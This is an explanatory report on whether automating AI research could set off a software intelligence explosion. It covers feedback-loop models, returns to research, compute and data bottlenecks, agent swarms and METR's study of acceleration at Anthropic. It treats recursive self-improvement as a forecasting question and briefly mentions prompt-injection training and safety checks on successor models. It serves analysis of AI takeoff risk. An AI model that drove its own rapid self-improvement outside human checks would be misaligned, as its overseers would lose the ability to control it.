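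Ord shows that ability can grow faster than exponentially without becoming infinite in a finite time. This equation suggests otherwise only because it uses a power of A. If the rate of increase is A × log A instead, ability grows as a double exponential. Starting from 10, it passes 500 after one unit of time and 24 million after two, yet it is finite on every date. To test any such rule, he adds up the time that each small step in ability takes. If the total for all the steps up to infinity is finite, ability becomes infinite at a finite time. Otherwise, growth keeps speeding up but ability stays finite.

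An economist might object that A × log A is too specific a rule to be likely. Ord replies that a power of A is also a very specific rule, and that economists chose it largely because it is convenient. He seems right, but which curve is correct may not matter for a forecast that ends in 2030, since the two can look much alike over a handful of doublings.

Ord's point about generation time, the length of one round of the loop, matters more in practice. If generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough, ability can reach infinity in a finite time even if every improvement is the same size. A reader's comment at Forethought quotes some of Ord's examples. If the first generation takes a year and the next ones take a half, a third and a quarter of a year, and so on, the total time grows without limit, so ability never reaches infinity in a finite time. If each generation takes half as long as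 the last, all of them fit within two years, and ability reaches infinity by then.

### Going round the loop

The growth equation assumes that AI already does all the research. Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists built a model that also covers the present, when AI does only part of it. In Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the main loop has three links. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. To get the strength of the whole loop, they multiply:

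loop gain = (capability from algorithms) × (research effort from capability) × (algorithms from research effort)

Suppose that algorithms improve by 1% and make AI 0.5% more capable, that this adds 0.2% to research effort, and that the extra effort eventually improves algorithms by another 0.2%. The loop gain is 0.2. The next round adds 0.04%, and the total approaches 1.25%, so the loop adds a quarter to the progress that comes from outside it. The loop would have to be five times as strong to sustain itself. One of the three links could become five times as strong, or each could become about 71% stronger, since 1.71 × 1.71 × 1.71 is about 5. If any link had a strength of zero, there would be no feedback, however strong the others were.

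The last link in the formula is r, the long-run return to research effort, which equals λ/β in Jones's equation. If AI does all the research, and a 1% gain in software efficiency allows 1% more AI researchers to run, the other two links multiply to 1. The loop gain then equals r, so the condition is again that r must exceed 1.

A loop's strength is the product of its links, and the strengths of separate loops add together. Besides the software loop, there is an economic one, in which better AI earns money that pays for chips and data, which produce better AI. A software loop of 0.6 and an economic loop of 0.5 would pass the threshold together, though each would be too weak alone. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) found that automated research can overcome diminishing returns through the economic loop combined with a technological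 one, in which progress in one field of research makes other fields more productive. Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loops to run more slowly and left them out of their estimate.

### What the estimate shows

They measured capability with Epoch AI's index, the ECI. Across the models in Epoch's data, a tenfold increase in computing power goes with a rise of about 15 points. If better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power, one more point requires algorithms that are about 15% more efficient. They set r to 1 because algorithms had been improving about threefold a year while research inputs grew at about the same rate.

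Given these two numbers, a model that scores one point higher must raise research effort by at least 15% for the extra research to produce the next point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured that effect directly. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated it from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. They compared this with February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any faster. The best models have gained about 16 points since then, so a fourfold gain comes to about 9% per point, below the 15% required.

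These numbers give a loop gain of a little under 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and report other measures that could replace it. The table shows what each would imply, assuming AI gave no help at the start.

| Gain in productivity over 16 points | Where the figure comes from | Loop gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | Low end of METR's survey of technical workers | 0.14 |
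| 2 times | High end of the same survey | 0.28 |
| 4 times | Anthropic's staff survey | 0.56 |
| 8 times | Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | 0.84 |

Productivity would have had to rise nearly 12-fold to reach a loop gain of 1. Even lines of code, which surely overstate the increase in research productivity, rose less than that.

But these are averages over more than a year, and the loop probably grew stronger during that time. If AI gave no help for the first 8 points and the whole fourfold gain came during the last 8, the loop gain over the last 8 would be about 1.1. Cunningham and colleagues think the link from capability to research is strengthening. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite a test of research decisions in which Anthropic's models from 2025 did better than human researchers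 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. They conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining but could become so soon.

### Narrow and broad capability

Cunningham and colleagues consider it important to distinguish narrow from broad capability, which a single score combines. The feedback loop needs AI that is good at finding better algorithms, which they call a narrow capability, and this can feed the loop without broad capability. The wider economy needs broad capability, such as dealing with customers or running a building site.

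AI might therefore improve its own benchmark scores faster and faster while its usefulness elsewhere rose slowly. That depends on how much of each improvement in algorithms carries over to other work. Suppose β = 1 again, the narrow loop has a gain of 1.1, and every 1% improvement in algorithms reduces the carry-over by 0.2%. For broad capability the sum is 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, so its progress slows down while progress in algorithms speeds up. This could happen if training on text and code were enough for AI to surpass people at designing algorithms, but other jobs needed data that nobody had collected.

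Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. A narrow acceleration could become broad if the narrow system discovered, for example, a way for models to learn from very little data while in use. AI 2027 relies on a discovery of this kind in its final stage.

The same problem can arise inside AI research. Training a model might involve two processes that each use half of the computing power, only one of which AI can improve. Eliminating that process's computing needs would double overall efficiency, and then progress would stall. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. The loop gain may be above 1 during a growth spurt, so even a reliable measurement above 1 wouldn't show how long the loop would sustain itself.

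### Why the estimates differ

Naam's estimate that the loop is five to ten times too weak corresponds to a loop gain of 0.1 to 0.2. He charts the loop's strength using the model by Cunningham and colleagues, so he disagrees with them about its inputs. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam gives more weight to what researchers produce than to how productive they feel. He points out that OpenAI's use of tokens (the pieces of text that models process) grew 124-fold per researcher, while the number of experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. Using 1.6 instead of 4 in the calculation above gives a loop gain of 0.19.

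Another calculation gives nearly the same number. Cunningham and colleagues cite an older estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training a model. If labour counts for a third of research effort, making researchers four times as productive raises the total only about 1.6-fold. Naam's range is therefore quite plausible for the recent past.

A loop gain of 0.1 to 0.2 fits less well with the latest reports. It should eventually make progress 11 to 25% faster than without the loop, but *Iron Makes Iron* reports that METR found Anthropic progressing at about twice its earlier rate. If AI caused all of that speed-up and it lasted, the loop gain would be about 0.5. A weaker loop could also double the pace for a while after a sudden improvement in the tools.

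#### How fast algorithms improve

The value of r is as uncertain as the productivity figure. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms for pre-training cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, and Cunningham and colleagues used that number. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found slower progress in pre-training, particularly for small models. Two later estimates, one by Parker Whitfill and colleagues and one by Ho for Epoch AI, cover every stage of training and are higher. If research inputs grow threefold a year, the estimates imply these values:

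| Estimate | Improvement in algorithms per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| Ho, 2026 | 10 times | 2.1 |

Since r multiplies everything else in the loop, its highest value combined with Anthropic's fourfold gain would give a loop gain of about 1.2, and its lowest combined with the bottom of METR's survey would give 0.05. The 1.2 figure relies on the most generous estimate of algorithmic progress and a productivity figure that even the people who used it think is too high, so a loop gain below 1 is the better guess for now. But the data can't rule out a stronger loop.

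Research inputs may also now be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If algorithmic progress hasn't sped up to match, r is lower than the table shows.

#### What happens after full automation

Much of the disagreement with Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, is about which loop to measure. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, is about a system that can handle the entire research process. The loop gain for such a system would be r alone, and the values in the table fall on both sides of 1. Naam describes his range as a calibration of today's loop. The loop gain might be 0.2 while people still do much of the research and very different once AI does all of it,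 so Naam's range for today's loop doesn't refute Forethought's argument.

Naam has a separate argument against the fully automated loop, about λ. By his account, Eth and Davidson's illustrative model assumes that twice as many researchers write twice as many papers, so λ is 1. He says that a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, including Hinton and Bengio, assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. That is a λ of about 1.4, well above the limit in Jones's theory.

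The experiments Naam cites show much smaller gains from running more agents on a hard problem. Some gains look logarithmic, so that going from 100 agents to 1,000 helps only as much as going from 10 to 100, and others level off. Logarithmic returns would keep the loop from sustaining itself, because if each doubling of software needs a fixed percentage more research, the number of agents would have to grow far faster than the software that runs them.

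A METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe gives him some support. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Their first improvements were cheap, but their gains levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors, whose labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, hit diminishing returns much later.

However, experiments that put many agents on one problem may understate what they can do across a whole laboratory. Naam agrees that independent jobs can scale in proportion to the number of agents, and a laboratory has many such jobs. OpenAI also had about 10,000 agents working at once when its system solved the Millennium Prize problem, though that doesn't show how many it needed. The historical values of r are also inconclusive, because they come from companies that roughly tripled their research inputs, mostly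 people and chips, each year. A company that suddenly added a million copies of one model might get much less from each copy.

#### Rising costs

According to Noahpinion's summary of their work, Garicano and Imas found that AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of it costs more than the last. They also fitted an economic model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

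In the growth equation, ideas getting harder to find means only that β is above zero, which Forethought also assumes and which was true of chips. A rise in the resources needed for each step of progress is also hard to interpret if the steps are points on an index like the ECI, because the scale is built so that each point takes about 15% more efficiency or computing power than the last. These findings make an explosion less likely than it would be if ideas stayed equally easy to find, but they don't show that r is below 1.

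#### Algorithms that need bigger computers

The growth equation leaves out the computing power that researchers use for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) explains that the loop would die out if extra thinking couldn't make up for a shortage of computing power. This is one reason experts "disagree wildly", as *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts it.

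Growth in computing power can also distort the estimates of r. Many new algorithms help little in a small training run but a great deal in a large one. In a hypothetical example from Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, a mixture-of-experts design is only 1.1 times as efficient as the older design in a small run, but four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times as large. If companies make their runs larger every year, some of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from the larger runs. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips wouldn't get that part of the gain.

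Davidson agrees that this counts against a software explosion, but he thinks the effect is small because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, or 40 to 50% every three months, so a comparison over three months would include little benefit from larger training runs. His argument wouldn't apply to estimates that compare models several years apart.

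Cunningham and colleagues suggest another reason this limit may not be fixed. Companies kept making their runs larger, which may be why researchers found algorithms that work best in large runs. If computing power stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that get more out of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

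## Whether compute, experiments and data hold it back

An AI lab that suddenly had a million automated researchers would still have to test their ideas on the chips it already owned. If most ideas in AI research can be tested only by training a model, many of those researchers would spend their time waiting for chips to become available.

The simplest version of this worry is a piece of arithmetic. Suppose that 80% of a project can be sped up k times and the other 20% can't be sped up at all. Then:

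speed-up of the whole = 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/k)

If the automated part runs 10 times as fast, the project runs about 3.6 times as fast. Speeding up that part 100 times makes the project 4.8 times as fast, and speeding it up a million times makes the project just under 5 times as fast. Thorstad's general argument from bottlenecks uses the same calculation.

The ceiling rises as the slow part shrinks. If a laboratory halves the slow part from 20% to 10%, the ceiling doubles from 5 to 10. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this effect in a model of AI research, in which better technology gets more research out of each chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. But the model deliberately leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. It covers when AI can replace human thinking, and a laboratory that had replaced all of it could still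 be short of chips.

### How well thinking can replace experiments

Researchers can sometimes replace experiments with more thinking, or thinking with more experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). If σ is 2 and researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a company that keeps its costs down will use about 2% more computing power per researcher. The two inputs are good substitutes if σ is above 1. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits what the other can do.

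The usual formula for research effort, with C for experiment compute and L for research labour, is:

effort = (0.2 × C^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.8 × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The weights of 0.2 and 0.8 are invented to match the example above. If C and L both start at 1 and only L grows, effort rises as follows (at σ = 1 and σ = 0 the formula needs its limiting forms):

| σ | 100 times as many researchers | A million times as many |
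|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67 times the effort | 640,000 times |
| 1 | 40 times | 63,000 times |
| 0.9 | 32 times | 7,300 times |
| 0.5 | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 0 | No change | No change |

The formula reduces to the simple arithmetic at σ = 0.5, with the same ceiling of 5, but at σ = 0.9 the ceiling is nearly two million, which is too high to matter much in practice. Someone who expects limited computing power to stop a fast takeoff therefore has to show that σ is well below 1.

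Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu apply this to the software loop in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* An explosion is possible if σ is above 1, provided the loop also passes the threshold for self-sustaining growth. If σ is below 1, growth can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without help from AI.

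### What the companies' choices show

Whitfill and Wu then tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They collected staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the computing power used for training, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They looked at how much companies changed research computing per employee when wages changed relative to the price of computing.

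They ran the analysis two ways, with opposite results. With raw computing power as the input, σ was 2.58, which suggests that computing power and labour are good substitutes. σ fell to −0.10 when they instead used the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its leading model. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

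Both results come from the same history. A unit of computing became much cheaper relative to wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests that it can replace labor. But the leading models grew so fast that the price of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages. By that measure, computing became more expensive relative to labor while its share of spending grew, which suggests that companies can't manage without it.

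The data can't show which description is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and every year. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. An estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues puts 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 into experiments and 10% into final training runs, a ratio of nine to one, which is 27 times the ratio Whitfill and Wu used. If their ratio were wrong by the same factor throughout, the results would not be affected, because the method relies on changes over time, but nobody outside the companies knows whether the true ratio was constant.

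The second version is worth taking seriously despite its weaker data, because accounting for the size of the leading model completely changed the answer. That shouldn't have happened if raw computing power were the right input. Even so, Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and see what each team achieves. A cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the computing power, and with both.

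### Getting more from the same chips

A forecast of a fast takeoff requires automated researchers to learn so much more from each chip that they make a few years' progress in one year, but it doesn't require them to replace experiments with thinking indefinitely.

The most obvious way to get more from the same chips is to run smaller experiments. If a test a thousandth of the size of the leading model reliably predicts results at full size, the chips needed for one full-size test can run a thousand small ones. Whitfill and Wu include this in their second version and find that if the ratio between the two sizes is fixed, it doesn't affect whether an intelligence explosion happens, because human researchers benefit from it too. It would matter if automated researchers became better than people at predicting large runs from small ones. They might, but some improvements, such as the mixture-of-experts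 design in Davidson's example, do very little in a small run, so a small test could lead a researcher to reject them.

Automated researchers could also choose their experiments more carefully. If one tested idea in ten works, perfect judgement would make every test succeed and produce ten times as many improvements from the same chips. But this gain can happen only once, and a laboratory whose tests already succeed half the time could at most double its output this way.

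Better software gets more out of the same chips. AlphaEvolve found improvements that cut the time needed to train Google's language models by 1%, and later systems may find much larger ones. But Whitfill and Wu point out that such gains speed up the leading model's training run as much as the experiments. If the laboratory uses them to train a more capable leading model on the same chips, it can run no more near-frontier experiments than before. It can run more experiments only if it accepts using models that are falling behind the frontier. Cancelling its final training runs would not help much either, because if experiments already take 90% of the computing power, giving them the rest would increase them by only a ninth.

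Another reply is that companies have overcome past bottlenecks. For example, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in June 2025 that attempts to make AI agents cooperate had not worked very well. A little over a year later, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, the company had 10,000 of them working together on a mathematical problem. This is a good reason to doubt claims that a particular obstacle can't be overcome. It is weaker evidence that companies could overcome obstacles with a fixed stock of chips, because their computing power was growing several-fold a year when they overcame the earlier ones. METR forecast no significant bottleneck at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but Anthropic is only one company and is still buying chips.

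### Data for work that is hard to check

AI can generate its own practice in mathematics and coding, but other skills are harder to practise that way. According to Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, companies have tried hard to make training on checkable tasks improve other skills, with little success so far. Its example is GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that scored 60% on a test of clinical diagnosis, only 15% higher than GPT-5, even though such models can solve open mathematical problems.

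Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks a shortage of data will slow AI research as well. He told Transformer that the work includes coordinating dozens of research projects and running computing clusters the size of small cities. Much of what people know about these jobs has never been written down, and some of the knowledge needed depends on studies nobody has carried out yet, so even an algorithm that learned efficiently would lack the data to learn from.

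Reed's example is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips. He imagines every employee wearing a camera, explaining each action aloud and answering the AI's questions. He suspects that collecting enough material to start would take months, that the first attempt to train on it would fail, and that researchers would then need more time to learn how to use it. He expects such delays to lengthen a takeoff by several years.

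Companies that supply training environments see a similar shortage. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds them for several leading AI companies. Some of its environments teach models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Experts in such attacks have to design the tasks, and the supply of good experts is limited. McIntyre warned that companies trying to go too fast would "just produce slop".

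Davidson answers that people learn from far less data. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo needed to train its cars, so he argues that a much better learning algorithm must be possible. He also expects money to help. Transformer reports that over two years, AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year. They still spend tens of billions on computing, and they already use some of that computing to generate data.

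The teenager's example shows that efficient learning is possible, but not that automated researchers would discover how to do it within months. A teenager also starts with years of experience moving around in the world. Patel expects automated researchers to improve the data themselves, but Transformer quotes his suspicion that models will need "mind-stretching amounts" of examples from human experts in every skill.

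Cunningham and colleagues distinguish pre-training data from the data used in later training. Filtering pre-training text seems to give a company a one-time boost. The supply of material for later training might keep growing, because researchers are still learning to build good training environments and AI could help design them. If so, the shortage would ease first for tasks that a program can score. AI research has many such tasks, so a lack of data looks more likely to limit how far the gains spread than to stop the software loop from starting.

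### Waiting for training runs

Forethought considers training time one of the two main obstacles to a fast loop, along with the fixed supply of computing power for experiments. More researchers can't make a training run finish sooner, and three-month runs would allow only four rounds a year.

The length of a training run is partly a choice, though. When software becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a better model in the same time, or an equally good model in half the time. After three doublings, a model that once took three months to train could take about eleven days. A company in a hurry could therefore accept less capable models to complete more rounds.

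Faster training helps most early on. It doesn't shorten the time needed to test each new model, or to check its safety, which people may insist on before they let it design its successor. Ideas that show their value only in very large runs would still have to be tested at that scale.

### Many agents at once

Even with plenty of chips, a million agents may not achieve a million times as much as one. In his second essay for Noahpinion, Naam distinguishes between solving more problems in a given time, which extra agents are good at, and solving harder ones. He thinks the self-improvement loop will need conceptual breakthroughs before it can sustain itself, and that these depend much more on solving harder problems.

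He also ranks the ways returns can diminish. If output grows with the square root of the number of agents (a power of 0.5), doubling output takes four times as many agents. At a power of 0.2 it takes 32 times as many, and at a power of 0.1 it takes 1,024 times as many. The logarithmic gains he found for larger teams on hard problems are weaker still.

Understanding AI reports that in Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 5.5 gained most from going from one agent to 10, and much less beyond that. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had longer. Brown attributed OpenAI's Millennium Prize result mainly to the strength of the model, and doubted that the agents' teamwork deserved even 10% of the credit. OpenAI never tested whether 1,000 agents would have done nearly as well as 10,000, because such runs are expensive.

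How much a team of AI agents improves on a single agent also depends on the task. In Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, teams built from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models made very large gains on work that could be divided up. On work where each step depended on the one before, they often gained little or did worse than a single agent. AI research includes both kinds of work. A laboratory can test a hundred unrelated ideas at once, but an experiment that builds on an earlier result has to wait for that result.

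Agents may get better at working together. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that companies would train agents to cooperate instead of relying on elaborate written instructions to organise them. Brown says OpenAI now does this. In September 2026, researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, found that teams beat single agents on certain tests even when the single agent had ample time, and that only a team could finish one task. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress along the way, and a good deal of AI research is like this. The study covered only a few examples, so its findings may not apply widely.

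Ord's estimate lies between Naam's pessimism and the assumption that twice as many agents do twice as much. He assumes research speed grows with the number of agents working in parallel, raised to a power λ. He puts λ at 0.5 to 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol, about the same as economists find for human teams. If that held at every scale, a million times as many agents would do research 1,000 to 16,000 times as fast. Brown doesn't expect even a hundredfold speed-up soon, though he doesn't rule out a threefold one. A λ of 0.5 to 0.7 would therefore not hold a laboratory back much by itself, but a λ that fell as the swarm grew would, as would waiting for experiments.

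The historical estimates of r, the returns to research effort, already include the efficiency normally lost by working in parallel, so they would still hold for an AI swarm that divided up work as well as a human team does. But Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* warns that the difficulty of dividing up research may matter much more when research inputs grow extremely quickly. Even if r has been above 1 historically, it could then fall below 1 just as the swarm became enormous.

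### One year or ten

Within a single year, a company has to work mostly with chips it already owns or has on order. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, but that growth is already part of the present pace of progress, so it can't explain a sudden speed-up. In a year-long takeoff, automated researchers would have to get the extra progress from better experiments and software. The length of large runs and the shortage of expert data would matter most over a period this short, because a delay of a few months would use up much of it. The limits on swarms could change faster, since a company can train its agents to work together better without building anything.

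Over a decade, the stock of chips would become about 58 times as large even if it grew by only 50% a year. There would be time for dozens of large training runs, and for the years of trial and error that Reed expects. The limits would be electricity, money and permission to build. In the first three months of 2026, at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues quote. Spending on chips also can't grow faster than the economy forever.

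Clark summarises an argument by Patel that computing power could cost more than 10 times as much in the coming years, until robots take over enough of the supply chain to bring the price back towards the cost of raw materials and tools. If laboratories still bid up the price of chips once automated researchers were plentiful, that would suggest that thinking is a poor substitute for experiments. If σ is close to zero, progress over the decade would depend on how quickly companies could build and power new chips, and adding more automated researchers would do very little to speed it up.

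## What measurements inside and outside the laboratories show

If shortages of chips or data were already holding back AI research, an AI company's internal records should show it. Outsiders have seldom seen those records and have had to rely on public benchmarks and what the companies chose to publish. Anthropic let METR study its internal data for eleven weeks for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded on 5 November that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

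Other measurements are harder to reconcile. Public benchmark scores show little acceleration over the past year, and OpenAI's agents still fail at most research tasks that would take a person a few hours, but Anthropic's staff say AI makes them 12 times as productive.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the project from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, staff numbers, the computing power used for training, spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research that agents had done on their own. METR took no payment, though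 Anthropic supplied free tokens.

METR reached its own conclusions, but it depended on Anthropic for the data. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive and kept some topics out of the interviews. It could also redact any non-public information before publication. METR wrote about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

On the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, though METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani, quotes METR as saying that Anthropic appears to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

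METR's broader estimate also draws on evidence it couldn't publish. It thinks Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR's team disagreed about some of this.

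#### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. That doesn't mean AI does 80% of the research. If the earlier pace was 1 and the present pace is 2, AI is responsible for 0.8 of the increase, and without it the pace would be 1.2. The research speed-up, meaning how much faster progress runs because of AI, is then:

2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

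The same calculation gives about 1.2 and 2.1 at the ends of METR's range. These figures exclude any help AI was already giving before October 2025, which may have been small.

The 80% is also a guess about October 2026, not an average over the whole year. METR thinks other causes, which it hasn't named publicly, probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since.

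METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster. This makes the doubling more striking than it first looks. Suppose that larger training runs supplied half of the earlier progress and still supply the same amount each year. For the total to double, everything else has to triple:

- **Before:** 0.5 from larger runs + 0.5 from everything else = 1
- **Now:** 0.5 from larger runs + 1.5 from everything else = 2

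METR had not expected a clear acceleration, because research gets harder and past progress depended heavily on growing compute. Other inputs would have to increase remarkably to double the pace.

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them. Fully autonomous work contributes less, though METR saw signs that it would soon matter more. If the estimate is right, a laboratory can double its pace while people still direct the work, which is the mildest form of what people call recursive self-improvement. Handing over the rest of the work might not bring another doubling, because the remaining jobs may be the ones AI does worst.

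#### METR's own doubts

METR gives three reasons it might have overestimated the acceleration: it may have given too little weight to causes other than AI, the AECI concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. It might also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had recently risen again and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than models' real-world effects.

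An unusually slow baseline can exaggerate the acceleration. If a company now gains 26 points a year and used to gain 13, its pace has doubled. But if 13 was a bad spell and the company would normally have gained 17, the same 26 points is only about a 1.5-fold acceleration, and the case that AI caused a speedup is much weaker.

### Twice as fast on what scale

A claim that progress has doubled in speed means little without a unit. Suppose the time horizon of the best models rises over three years from one hour to two, then four, then eight. The speed of progress doubles each year if measured in hours gained, but stays constant if measured in doublings.

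METR's comparison uses points on the AECI, where Anthropic's earlier progress was roughly linear. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it estimated the rate of that earlier progress at about 13.6 points a year. If METR started from a similar rate, Anthropic is now gaining about 26 points a year.

On Epoch's scale, a tenfold increase in computing power goes with a gain of 15 points. If the points here are about the same size, Anthropic's models used to improve each year as much as they would have from an eightfold increase in computing power, and now improve as much as they would from a 50-fold increase. That is a real change in pace, but it doesn't show that each year's models give a researcher or an accountant twice as much extra help as before.

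Time horizons are misleading too, although they seem easier to interpret because they are in hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. METR's usual method assumes that each doubling of the time a person needs makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the data, and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly all equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises with length much as METR assumes. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Once a model can do the first few tasks in the 2-to-30-minute range, it will soon do most of them, and its time horizon will rise sharply.

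An index avoids this problem because it works out how hard each benchmark is from the models' own results, without using human time. But people who then convert its points back into hours bring the problem back. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* does this for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months after releasing Opus 4.6. Starting from Opus 4.6's time horizon of about 12 hours, the jump in the index works out at 2.86 doublings:

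12 hours × 2^2.86 ≈ 87 hours

That would be more than two working weeks. The calculation is reasonable if the relation between points and hours stays the same for longer tasks, but METR's tasks were too short to test that.

#### A jump or a faster trend

Anthropic fitted its earlier trend to only eight models, so a single unusual model can look like a change of pace. Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the trend, which is about five months' progress at the old rate. One such jump in a year of otherwise ordinary progress would raise the company's annual gain from 13.6 points to 19.4. Its pace would seem to have risen 1.4-fold, but the next year's gain would return to 13.6 points.

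Opus 4.7, which came out after Mythos Preview, was only about one point above the old trend. Because it was weaker than Mythos Preview, it couldn't move the frontier, so its result wasn't evidence that progress had slowed again or that the faster pace would last.

The unreleased models make it less likely that a single jump is the whole explanation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training in July, in August to September, and in September to October. Anthropic had reported a 1.7-fold acceleration in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR got a higher figure because it added data from newer, unreleased Anthropic models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone could still support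 the explanation of a single jump at Mythos, but that the internal models rule it out. This seems right if the internal models' scores are comparable with those of the public models, but readers have to trust Anthropic and METR on that.

The choice of companies matters more than the choice of models. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's figure falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when models from every developer are included. METR suggests two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent rise look steeper than it was. Or other companies may train their models more closely to the benchmarks, so that adding them hides part of a real acceleration. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1, which would be hard to notice, to 2.9, which would be nearly a tripling.

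### What the public scores show

Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards). Most of METR's baseline period falls after that date. A doubling at Anthropic since October 2025 would therefore add to a pace that was already fast for the industry.

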